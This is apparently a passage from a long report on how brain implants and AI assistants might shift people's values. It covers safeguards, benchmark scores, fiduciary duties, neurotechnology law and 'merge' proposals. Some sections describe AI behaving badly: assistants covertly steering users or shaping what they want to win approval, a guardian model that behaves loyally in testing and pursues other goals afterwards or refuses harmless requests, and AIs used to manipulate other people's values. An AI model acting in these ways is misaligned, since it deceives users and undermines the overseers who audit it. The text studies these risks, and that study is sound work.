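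Military brain devices are so far mostly sensors. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* mentions headphones that track attention for the US Air Force and a helmet under development to monitor helicopter pilots. He expects later versions to stimulate the brain too, and thinks a soldier could agree to use one without understanding what it was doing to him from moment to moment. Asking for consent more often would not fix this, since the soldier couldn't report an influence he hadn't noticed.

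An employer can apply pressure without giving an order. Suppose ten colleagues compete for a promotion worth 100 points to each, and an implant makes someone four times as likely to win as a colleague without one. The implant also makes users care less about their families, and each colleague currently counts that change as a loss of 5 points.

- If nobody has the implant, each has a 10% chance of promotion, worth 10 points.
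- If one person gets it, her chance rises to 4 in 13, or about 31%. After the loss of 5 points, that is worth about 26.
- If everyone gets it, each is back to a 10% chance, worth only 5 points after the loss.
- Someone who refuses when the other nine have it has a 1 in 37 chance, worth less than 3 points.

Each of the ten people does better by accepting the implant, whatever the others do, but when they all accept, together they end up with half of what they started with. Nobody has threatened anyone, and all ten could sign a valid consent form. Individual consent can't solve this, because each of them would prefer that nobody had the implant, and a consent form only lets them decide for themselves.

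Whether the pressure is acceptable depends largely on what happens to someone who says no. A pilot has a real choice if she can refuse and move to a ground job at the same rank, but much less of one if refusing would end her career. The same question comes up when she leaves, because if the air force owns and maintains the implant, she may have to give it back on retirement or stay in service to keep it.

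## Which safeguards could protect an augmented person's values?

A person may stop wanting the safeguard that protects her values. Marta, the bookkeeper whose stimulator made her love risk, would be most annoyed by a warning about risk when she most needed it. So it matters whether a safeguard works even if the user doesn't notice a problem.

### Switches, breaks and speed limits

The simplest safeguard is to let users pause, adjust or switch off the system, and undo its actions. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI that works through augmented and virtual reality, would let users look at their options without the AI's nudges and turn off one kind of help without losing the rest. Piumsomboon also suggests testing whether people can find these controls, and how long they take to regain control after the AI has been in charge.

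Such controls help users who notice and dislike an influence, such as a man who despises gambling but starts to gamble under stimulation. They do little for Marta, who likes the change, and an off switch would bring back her tremor. A button that restored the settings from three months ago would be less drastic, though old settings can stop working as a disease progresses.

Scheduled breaks don't depend on the user noticing anything. Someone might put her assistant away every Sunday, or a clinic might return a stimulator to its original settings for a week twice a year. The breaks are meant to interrupt the slow loop in which a user and a system reinforce each other. Suppose each day of use strengthens a leaning by 1%, while friends and experience pull it 1% of the way back to its original strength every day, whether or not the assistant is used. With daily use, the leaning never stops growing.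 With one day off a week, it settles at seven times its original strength, and with every other day off, at twice. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a token break achieves little.

Breaks from an AI assistant also fail if nothing takes the assistant's place, so they don't help someone who talks to no one else. Pausing an implant can endanger a psychiatric patient, and a change in her values may outlast any break her doctor would allow.

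A speed limit restricts how much a device may change its own settings in a given time, so that the user, her relatives and her clinician can notice a change before it becomes large. But small steps add up, and a stimulator that may raise its output by 2% a week could nearly triple it in a year (1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8). The device therefore also needs a limit on total change from a fixed starting point, like the range that clinicians already set for adaptive stimulators.

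Even a total limit applies to the device rather than the person. Chen's voltage tests suggest that moving the current by about a millimetre can greatly affect mood. A strict limit could also delay treatment when symptoms suddenly get worse.

Logs could expose an influence that the user can't see, such as an adviser that steers her towards its maker's products. The system would record what it sensed, what it recommended or changed, and why. An independent reviewer could inspect the record, but would have to read a lot of it. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, the biased assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so a reviewer who read 50 at random would have an 18% chance of finding no mention.

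A log shows what an assistant suggested but not what it left out. If a retired teacher asked for ideas for a free month and the assistant never mentioned volunteering, the log wouldn't reveal the omission. Reviewers could look for omissions by sending the same request from invented users who differ in only one respect and comparing the answers. Logs also create a risk, because a full record of someone's conversations or brain signals would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate that person.

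An assistant could also remind users of values they stated earlier. Piumsomboon imagines an adviser that tells someone weighing a decision, "you previously prioritised family time". A more ambitious version, the Purpose Amplifier, would periodically compare how people spend their time with what they have said matters to them, and show where their habits are leading.

Reminders of a person's stated values are useful to someone who has drifted from them without noticing. A man who once wrote that he wanted to see more of his brother, and hasn't rung him since March, may be grateful for a reminder from his AI assistant. If he has changed his mind about his brother, the reminder pushes him towards a goal he no longer has. The assistant can also steer him by choosing which values to mention. If its maker sells holidays, it may remind him that he valued adventure but not that he valued thrift.

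Piumsomboon recognises the risk of covert steering and would let users edit their stated goals, challenge what the AI infers about them and see the reason for each prompt. The prompts would fade as people formed their own habits. Designers should also avoid judging a life by a single number such as screen time, because both software and people learn to improve that number without improving the person's life.

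Piumsomboon presents these ideas as hypotheses. One proposed test compares people who receive the AI's nudges with people who don't. The design has failed if the nudged people get better results but are less able to explain their choices in terms of their own goals.

### Why following a person's wishes may not be enough

All these controls restrain a system without changing what it is built to achieve. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose changing the goal itself. Many safety researchers aim for intent alignment, which means an AI that does what people want. Mitelut and his co-authors argue that this is not enough, because the AI can help shape what people want. Feeling in control is poor protection, since people can feel in control when they are not. A system that seeks approval can win it more easily if people's goals are simple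 and predictable, so it may learn to make those goals simpler.

In their formal version, an intent-aligned system chooses the action *a* that it expects the person to rate most highly, given her intent *I*. They add a separate term for her future agency. In simplified notation, the AI chooses *a* to maximise

E[her rating of *a*, given *I*] + *K*(*F*, *a*)

*F* is the total value of the goals open to her. Each goal's value depends on what it would add to her long-term well-being and whether she could achieve it. *K* recalculates that total after the action, but if a goal has lost value, it multiplies that goal's value by a penalty factor, ζ, so that gains elsewhere can't easily make up for the loss. The full version also counts the goals of everyone else the action affects.

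Suppose a woman has a career worth 6, a choir worth 4 and friendships worth 5. Her assistant could recommend a moderate plan that raises her career to 8, or a demanding one that raises it to 14 but leaves so little time for the choir that its value drops to 1. Without a penalty, the demanding plan scores 20 and the moderate plan 17. If ζ is −3, the choir counts as −3 instead of 1 under the demanding plan, which then scores 16, below the moderate plan's 17.

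However, the formula fails if the demanding plan ends her singing altogether. The choir would then be worth 0, and ζ times 0 is still 0, so the plan would score 19 and win. The AI could therefore abolish a goal that it was not allowed to damage. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would fix this. If the AI subtracted twice the loss, for example, the plan would score 19 − 8 = 11.

Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations to see how little influence could narrow someone's choices. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. Over 10,000 steps, random events change how much she values each action, but she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add a truthful AI that knows her values. It recommends whichever action it thinks is most valuable to her, and each recommendation shifts her values by 1/200 as much as the random events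 do. One action gradually crowds out the others.

Tiny nudges can shift a person's values if they keep pushing in the same direction, because they add up while random pushes largely cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value has typically moved about 100 from where it started. The same number of nudges of size 0.005, all in the same direction, would move it by 50.

An AI that knew only the person's starting values did less damage but still narrowed her choices. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of an action preserved her choices much better, though the researchers call this result trivial. They also built the problem into the simulation by assuming that the AI's advice changes how much she values things. The simulation therefore shows what would happen to people who are that easily influenced, and the eight-week persuasion experiment suggests that many people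 are not.

Nobody knows how to calculate *K* for a real person, because it requires predicting how an action will affect all her future goals and everyone else's. Mitelut and colleagues accept that this would take a lot of computation, and suggest starting with a check against basic human rights. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge what preserves agency, because people won't be able to follow the consequences. This is uncomfortable because an AI that overrules a person's wishes to protect her future agency reduces her agency now. People also often close off options on purpose. Having a child, for example, means giving up other lives one could have led, and a system with this penalty might advise against it.

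The central claim holds despite these problems. If an AI can influence what someone wants, doing what she wants doesn't by itself show that it has treated her well.

### Do today's assistants support agency?

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a rule against steering users towards the model's own agenda. Models are also supposed to follow users' intentions, which Mitelut and colleagues consider insufficient by itself. However, these rules aren't evidence of how the models actually behave.

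Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI models' behaviour directly in *HumanAgencyBench*. They used one model to write requests from imaginary users, kept 500 for each of six behaviours, and sent them to 25 models. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high mark | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask clarifying questions** | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
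| **Avoid value manipulation** | Accepting a user's unusual value and helping them act on it | 42.1% |
| **Correct misinformation** | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| **Defer important decisions** | Leaving a major life decision to a user who wants the model to make it | 39.2% |
| **Encourage learning** | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| **Maintain social boundaries** | Declining to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

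These are average marks, so 42.1% doesn't mean that the models respected users' values in 42.1% of cases.

In the value-manipulation test, the user holds an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. For example, a user who cares deeply about palindromes might have to choose between salaries of $50,005 and $60,000. A model loses marks if it steers the user towards the extra money. The researchers chose unusual values because moral or political ones might have triggered the models' safety filters.

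Meta's and xAI's models were among the best at accepting users' values on this test, averaging 56.2% and 52.0%. Anthropic's averaged only 25.1%, although they did best overall across the six behaviours. Part of the reason may be that a model can do well on this test just by following instructions. On the test of deferring important decisions, xAI's models did worst, with 17.8%, and Anthropic's did best, with 59.5%.

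A high score for accepting odd values is not clearly good. If a man wants to give up nearly $10,000 a year for a palindrome, a friend would at least ask him about it. The test is also of limited use for value drift, because it rewards a model for serving whatever the user values now. An assistant that helped the new Marta buy a faster motorcycle could score well, while one that reminded her of her old caution might lose marks. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested only single messages, and warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

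Human judges disagreed about which replies supported agency. When 468 people scored 900 of the replies, their agreement with one another was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Scores from o3 agreed more closely with the average human score, at 0.58.

The newest models in the published results are from summer 2025 and include GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their developers have since replaced them, and scores changed so much between generations that these results are a poor guide to current assistants. Twelve older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% with Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% with Claude 4, so support for human agency evidently doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

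### An AI with a lawyer's duties

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, doctor or trustee, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. The law imposes this duty because that person can't easily check the fiduciary's work. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to extend the duty to AI models that interpret brain signals and act on them. The user of such a model can't see how it has interpreted her signals, and it may act within milliseconds.

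One safeguard would be to give the AI fiduciary duties to its user, which would require it to put the user ahead of its maker, advertisers or anyone else. A duty of loyalty would rule out conflicts of interest and require the AI to disclose relevant facts. A duty of care would require that the AI be thoroughly tested and that it support the user's own decisions. A duty of confidentiality would restrict who could see the user's brain data.

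A separate AI, called the guardian model, would check each proposed action or transfer of data and block any that breached these duties. Suppose that, before a paralysed man is aware of deciding to reach for a glass, his brain shows signs that he is about to. The system could use those signs to prepare, so that his robotic arm responds better once he decides, but not to start the movement for him.

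Several checks could reveal a breach. The system would continually compare its predictions from early brain signals with what the user then consciously did, and recalibrate if the two diverged. Monitoring software would look for slow changes, such as a decoder that begins to favour interpretations that keep people engaged. It would also look for output that reflects the model's guesses more than the user's intention, which may happen as electrodes wear out and the model fills in missing signals. Independent auditors would run standard tests, and a committee with expertise in neuroscience and AI would look for subtle steering that automatic checks had missed. Legislation would give users a remedy if these checks found a breach.

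Most of these checks would catch a system that acts against the user's intentions, but not necessarily one that has changed them. If software has slowly made a man keener on shopping, its prediction that he is about to buy something will match what he consciously does, so comparing the two won't reveal the change. To detect it, auditors would need a record of his values from before he had the device.

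Bhattacharjee and colleagues discuss other ways the guardian could fail. It might learn to look loyal during tests and pursue other goals afterwards, or face a situation it wasn't trained for, such as a police demand for a patient's brain scans. It might also become so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.

A draft amendment to privacy law would impose fiduciary duties on any business that collects or processes neural data. Far more people use ordinary AI assistants than neural devices, but these assistants collect no neural data, so their makers would have no such duties. The duty of loyalty seems just as suitable for an assistant that advises people on marriage and money.

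### What the law protects

Most new law in this area protects information about the brain. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) argue that people have stronger claims to protection for neural data than for text or images, because neural data comes from the body and hospitals and researchers have traditionally handled it under strict rules. Colorado and California gave neural data special protection in their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but not conclusions drawn from other information, so an assistant's guess about someone's mood from her typing doesn't count as neural data. The Council of Europe's draft guidelines cover several topics, including consent, security and how long organisations may keep neural data.

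Such rules can limit manipulation indirectly, because a company that doesn't know when someone is vulnerable can't easily exploit that vulnerability. But a closed-loop implant could change its user's values without sending data to anyone.

Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. In the best-known case under the amendment, Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, objected to the American company Emotiv keeping recordings of his brain activity from a headset he had bought. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and told the authorities to examine the device. Girardi did not claim that the headset had changed his mind about anything, so the ruling gives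 little guidance on how the court would treat such a claim.

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, proposes the two rights that come closest to protecting a person's values. The right to mental integrity would protect people from harmful manipulation of their brain activity without their consent. The right to psychological continuity would stop others from altering a person's identity without consent, even if the change did no direct harm.

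Marta would have a weak claim of harm, because she thinks she is better off. The right to psychological continuity fits her case better, but she agreed to the stimulation and nobody set out to change her. Someone changed by conversations with an assistant would probably have no claim under either right, because Ienca and Andorno designed both for technology that acts on the brain.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether or not the systems use brain data. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one possible means of manipulation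 and exempts lawful medical treatment.

The strongest ban now in force would cover an assistant that secretly talked people into ruinous loans. It probably wouldn't cover the history reader whose assistant gradually taught him to prefer short videos, because nobody deceived him, the harm is hard to call significant, and he is now pleased with the result. A change in values that nobody intended may therefore fall outside the ban.

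UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers autonomy and freedom of thought as well as data, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks that protecting data is too narrow an aim. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, published in September 2026, the group describes "neuro-AI infrastructures", the systems of devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect brain data and reuse it to build AI products. These systems could infer mental states, adapt to each user and shape thinking through continuous feedback, though the group acknowledges that many of these abilities are still unevenly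 developed.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's five recommendations:

- Strengthen the protection of neural data and of conclusions drawn from it.
- Ensure the responsible development of AI models trained on brain data.
- Protect people from disproportionate control when others use such data in important decisions about them.
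- Build public bodies with the capacity to oversee these systems.
- Review how well existing EU law covers them.

Public oversight could help regulators notice a product that changes its users. But none of the five, as summarised, gives regulators a test for when such a change is unacceptable. Two months later, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the same group and the EU's chief scientific advisers called for stronger testing of AI uses that are hard to reverse. Regulators could reasonably apply such testing to systems that may change people's values.

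| Measure | Does it protect data or values? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws on neural data | Data | Binding |
| Chile's constitutional amendment | Both in its wording, but data in the 2023 ruling | Binding |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | People's decisions, and their values only indirectly | Binding |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Data and freedom of thought | Advisory |
| European Group on Ethics statement | Mainly data, with wider oversight of the systems | Advisory |
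| Right to mental integrity, as Ienca and Andorno define it | The mind, against harmful interference | Proposed |
| Right to psychological continuity | Identity, which includes values | Proposed |

Removing Rita Leggett's implant threatened her way of life, which is a different gap in protection. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses, but it is voluntary.

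### Paternalism, frozen values and vague rights

Any safeguard that works against the user's present wishes is somewhat paternalistic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that defining a user's best interests without limiting her autonomy is hard, and suggest letting her overrule the AI. In Marta's case, such an override would leave the decision to the self the stimulator had changed.

Strict rules for makers and light ones for users would avoid much of this. A rule that stops a company from profiting by changing Marta's values doesn't restrict her, but a rule against motorcycle racing does. The rule on companies wouldn't have helped with the change she actually went through, because it was an accident. For accidents, a required pause and a conversation with her doctor would restrict her less than a guardian that could refuse her requests.

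Safeguards tied to a person's original values could also keep her from changing. A cap on total change might have stopped a woman who once lived for her career from becoming a mother who turned down promotions without regret. Designers could limit the device's effects instead of the person's total change, but it is often impossible to tell which changes in a single person the device caused. A limit would work better as a trigger for review. Once her ratings had moved a set distance from the baseline, someone would ask whether she accepted the change. If she did, later changes would be measured from a new baseline. The clinic should also keep the original record so that it can still detect slow drift.

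Critics of new rights consider them unnecessary as well as vague, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity and international law protects freedom of thought. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, the debate seems to be ending, and several official bodies see no evident need for new rights. The Neurorights Foundation, once one of the most prominent advocates of such rights, has removed its call for them from its website. But the European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain computer interfaces BCIs recommendations to the European Commission* asks the EU to consider adding "identity integrity" to its fundamental rights. Experts at a conference session described in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy* were divided over a new right to mental privacy.

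A right to psychological continuity would be vague, as critics say. A judge might have to decide whether Mr B.'s passion for Johnny Cash was a change of identity or only of taste, and philosophers have no agreed test for this. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. For example, lawmakers could forbid manufacturers from training an implant's software to increase a signal of the user's satisfaction. An inspector could check the training records for violations without deciding which of the user's values are really her own.

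## What would value drift in augmented people mean for the long-term future?

So far, the harm from value drift has fallen mostly on one person and her family. It could reach much further if humanity relied on augmented people to cope with advanced AI, as several technologists and writers propose.

### Merging, keeping up and solving alignment

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known case for merging with AI in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. For him, merging could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet, and concluded that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Without a merge, he guessed, people would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over control.

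Altman thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media feeds, but the effects he described raise a problem for the plan. He wrote that he struggled to resist what the algorithms steered him toward, had found himself getting addicted to the internet, and was angry and unhappy more often. If that was the start of the merge, it was changing him in ways he did not endorse.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it was helping to fund a company that wants to connect "biological and artificial intelligence". That May, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this line with his earlier essay.

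Others present BCIs as a way to protect human agency. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto published in October, Pugnet (2026) argues that AI is improving faster than people's ability to direct it through keyboards and screens, which he calls the bandwidth problem. He thinks constraining AI from outside will work for a few years, but that the only lasting answer is to couple human values and intentions to it directly. In his view, BCIs would help in three ways: the brain would serve as a blueprint for an aligned AI, its signals would teach AI what people value, and the faster connection would let people keep up. He thinks humanity has only a short time to set the terms before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

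A third group wants more capable humans to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what is good for people. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues for human intelligence amplification (HIA) on the grounds that good outcomes are harder to produce than bad ones and need more ideas, especially if the first serious mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. It adds that few people think making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects possible counterarguments, includes the reply that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could disrupt them even if the present level isn't the best one.

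### Could an interface keep up?

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, doubts that merging is more than faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already do almost anything to an AI that a person with an implant could do, only more slowly. If an implant made human supervisors four times as effective and AI became twice as capable every year, the implant would buy two years. Pugnet's plan would offer more than speed if brain signals revealed values that people can't easily put into words, and niplav accepts that extra information might help an AI learn what people want.

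A model by Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a similar limit by a different argument. It assumes that a person's consent is genuine only if her own brain does the processing that settles it. Her brain has a capacity Φ, and it can't exchange more information with a machine than it can process. If *g* gives the amount of genuine deciding, which rises with brain capacity and with information exchanged, then

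genuine deciding ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ)

A more powerful machine can't raise the limit. If AI keeps improving exponentially, it will eventually surpass anyone who relies on an interface alone, unless they let the machine decide for them.

Kitamura suggests adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, because they would raise Φ itself. But Kitamura assumes that the new tissue's decisions would count as the person's own, even though the model also treats more tissue as a greater risk to the person's identity. Machine interfaces carry no identity risk in the model, because that risk is measured only by the size of the organoids. This is hard to accept, since electrodes have changed patients' moods within a minute.

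### The premise these plans share

All these plans assume that augmented people will keep values worth trusting. If someone keeps up with AI but no longer cares about what she wanted to protect, the plan has failed, even though a human is still in charge. More capable scientists would help only if they still wanted AI to be good for everyone.

The merger plan is the most exposed to value drift, because a person and an AI can reach agreement by the person adapting to the AI as well as by the AI adapting to the person. Suppose the person starts at 0 on some scale of values and the AI at 10. At each step she closes 5% of the gap between them and the AI closes 1%. They will end up agreeing at about 8.3, and she will have made five-sixths of the movement. An engineer who measured only the gap would consider this a complete success and miss how far her values had moved.

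Reading values directly from the brain wouldn't prevent this, because even an accurate reading of what she wants now would include anything the AI had taught her to want.

tsvibt's own argument adds to the concern. If good outcomes are narrow targets and most changes to a mind are for the worse, then an accidental change in an augmented person's values is also more likely to be a loss than a gain. Nobody can yet check how large such changes would be. Researchers at MIT write in *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* that the technology is too young, and the ethical obstacles too great, to study these effects on people directly.

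### Wei Dai's two problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, has described two ways in which AI could corrupt human values. In the first, the AI means well. Image-recognition software that works on ordinary photographs can fail on unfamiliar ones, or on ones altered to cause errors. Dai suspects that human values are similar, producing sensible judgments in familiar situations and almost random ones elsewhere.

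A helpful AI could take people into those unfamiliar situations by giving them power faster than their moral thinking can adjust, or by offering pleasures that part of their motivation can't resist. If they asked it for moral arguments, it could produce ones that are persuasive but wrong. Even if it honestly searched for what someone would like most, it might find the options that best exploit their weaknesses.

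One objection is that people can stop and reason, which has worked well in a world very unlike the one they evolved in. Dai answers that reasoning and gut feeling can go wrong in the same direction, as they do in cults. Even a very intelligent AI that saw the problem coming might need to ask its user a moral question and have no way of asking it without influencing her answer.

Dai's second problem involves hostile AI, or AI that serves someone else. In a world with many AIs, each owner could gain by using hers to shift other people's values in her favour, even if they lost more than she gained. Attack looks easier than defence, because the attacker can check whether the target now believes or does what she wants, and train an AI to achieve that. The defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, and that distinction is much harder to define than the attacker's goal.

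Someone could block every outside message, but then she would stop learning from other people. A person who thinks she may be wrong would lose far more this way than one who is certain of a few simple values. A contest of this kind would therefore favour the people least willing to reconsider their values.

Current evidence suggests such attacks are harder than Dai's argument implies, since eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved people's views on basic income. An AI that could write to the brain might do better. niplav points out that people have long experience of resisting manipulation by speech, but none of resisting direct manipulation of their neurons. Today's electrodes are far too crude for such manipulation, and an implant that only reads signals couldn't be used for it, though an AI could use those signals to learn more about its user's psychology.

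### From one person to a society

When many people's values drift for unrelated reasons, the changes largely cancel out. A shared influence prevents that. If *N* people's values each typically move by *σ*, and any two people's changes correlate at *ρ*, then the average typically moves by

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

For a million people with unrelated changes, that is a thousandth of *σ*. If *ρ* is only 0.04, perhaps because they all use the same assistant, it is 0.2*σ*. On an issue that splits the public evenly, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise support to about 58%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a small effect from a system that everyone uses could matter more to a society than a large effect from a rare implant.

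Competition could have a similar result even if people who refuse a value-changing augmentation keep their values, because they could lose influence as their share of wealth shrinks. Suppose the people who accept it start with 10% of a society's wealth, and their wealth grows 3% a year faster than everyone else's. They would hold about a third of the society's wealth after 50 years and more than half after 75.

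The same pressure could act on governments. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that one country might rush to build AGI because a rival was amplifying its citizens' intelligence and not sharing the method. Competition might also favor AI systems without people over merged human-AI systems. niplav expects that once AI outperforms people at most of the work, the human half of a merged system will slow it down.

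The people who augment first could have an outsized effect. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists several reasons for concern, though its author does not believe all of them:

- Early users might be unusually reckless or overconfident, since cautious people would wait.
- They might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another.
- Everyone else might trust them too much, and find it hard to tell when they were wrong or lying.
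- They might be more capable without being wiser, like a three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

A commenter on the essay offers some evidence for the last point. Millions of people have very high IQs, yet almost none work on AI risk, so intelligence may do little to improve judgement about what matters. The author replied that this was probably the most important open question. tsvibt's main answer to the danger of a small elite is wide access, which would also make the majority better at restraining people who misuse their abilities. But the first users usually get access before most people do, and in that time they might settle whose values the most powerful AI systems follow, or who may augment next. niplav also mentions an earlier analysis of how BCIs might help sustain permanent worldwide totalitarianism. A government that could detect or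 remove disloyalty would have little reason to fear a revolt.

Like Marta in her monthly reviews, a society might approve every step and still end up somewhere its earlier members would have hated. Voting on each step would not reveal this, because the people who would have objected most would no longer be there to vote.

### Have values always drifted?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI adds no special problem. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, recounts Hanson's debate with Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI. Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. Hanson replied that values have already changed enormously, on matters such as gender, family, work and religion, because humans adapt through culture much faster than other animals do through their genes. He asked whether people fear only faster change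 or a new kind of change.

Hanson accepts that AI may speed up value drift. He thinks this matters mainly to people who care about the next few centuries but not the distant future, since values would eventually become unrecognisable anyway.

History partly supports him. When people took up farming, many of their values seem to have changed because their way of life had, rather than the reverse. If that is the usual pattern, protecting people's values from their devices may achieve little in an economy that rewards different values. But culture can also persist by itself. For example, vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even where climate and crops are similar.

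There are two good replies to Hanson. The first, from *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, is that earlier people did not endorse the changes that came after them, so drift isn't acceptable just because it is normal. The second is that every past culture was limited by roughly the same human biology, which makes most people care about their children and dislike pain. Genetic engineering or direct changes to the brain could remove that limit. Hanson expects such changes too, but sees them as adding to a flexibility people already have.

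Hanson worries that modern cultures are drifting in harmful directions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says he has become slightly more optimistic about solving this if broadly human-level AI arrives before the present civilisation falls.

### Drift or lock-in?

Some people fear the opposite outcome, in which powerful AI permanently locks in today's values. If Britain had been able to do this in 1750, it would have preserved its acceptance of slavery. Today's values probably also include mistakes that later generations would want to correct, and a safeguard that stopped all drift would preserve those too.

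Others answer that this confuses learning with accidental changes in values. A man might want all people to flourish but believe that some race is less than human. If he meets people of that race, sees that he was wrong, and starts to care about them, he has corrected a belief while his ultimate value has stayed the same. A blow to the head that made him stop caring about anyone would change the ultimate value itself. On this view, an AI could safely lock in people's ultimate values while leaving their beliefs free to improve.

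The distinction is sound, but real people's values are hard to sort this way. Janet, the patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, came to care less about keeping friends after brain stimulation. The change still sounds like learning, because she thought her illness had made her adapt too much to others. She may not have known whether she had valued friendship for itself or because she feared upsetting people, and an AI that locked in her ultimate values would have had to decide which it was.

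It might be safer to protect the conditions under which people can notice and reverse a mistake, such as open argument, several competing AI systems and the freedom to live without AI. Even that is a choice of values, since some communities would rather live without open argument, but it leaves much more for later generations to decide.

### Slower augmentation, or none

The main alternatives to rapid augmentation through devices are slower biological methods and leaving unaugmented people in charge.

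| Plan | What has to go right | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Interfaces and merging** | People keep their values while closely connected to AI | The AI changes the people who are meant to guide it |
| **Slower biological augmentation** | AGI waits for decades | It arrives too late, or produces people who are abler but no wiser |
| **Unaugmented people in charge** | They can judge AI systems that they don't fully understand | They lose control, or simply do what the AI advises |

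The slower plan usually means choosing or editing embryos to make a future generation more intelligent. A baby has no earlier values to lose, so this avoids drift within one person's life, though parents and society might still fail to pass on their values. It also gives researchers time to see how the first cohort turns out before anyone relies on it.

The obvious difficulty is that augmentation may take too long. A reader replying to *New cause area*, a March 2026 essay in favour of HIA, notes that a child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher, while AGI might arrive within 15. The essay puts a pause in AI development first and treats more capable humans as the eventual solution. It estimates that having them in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

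Relying on unaugmented people avoids the risk that augmentation will change the overseers, but they may be unable to follow what they oversee. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses doubt that people can keep a collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion with machines. Unaugmented overseers may also become scarce, since anyone who consults an AI assistant all day already counts as augmented. Even if no one on a committee of officials has an implant, their values could still drift with those of the assistant they all use.

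The plans could be combined by having augmented people do the research while people who don't depend on the same systems keep a veto over decisions that are hard to reverse, such as which values to build into a powerful AI. Juries do something similar when they judge DNA evidence that none of them could have produced. Juries do this best when each side can call its own expert, so the people with the veto would need advice from augmented experts who use different systems.
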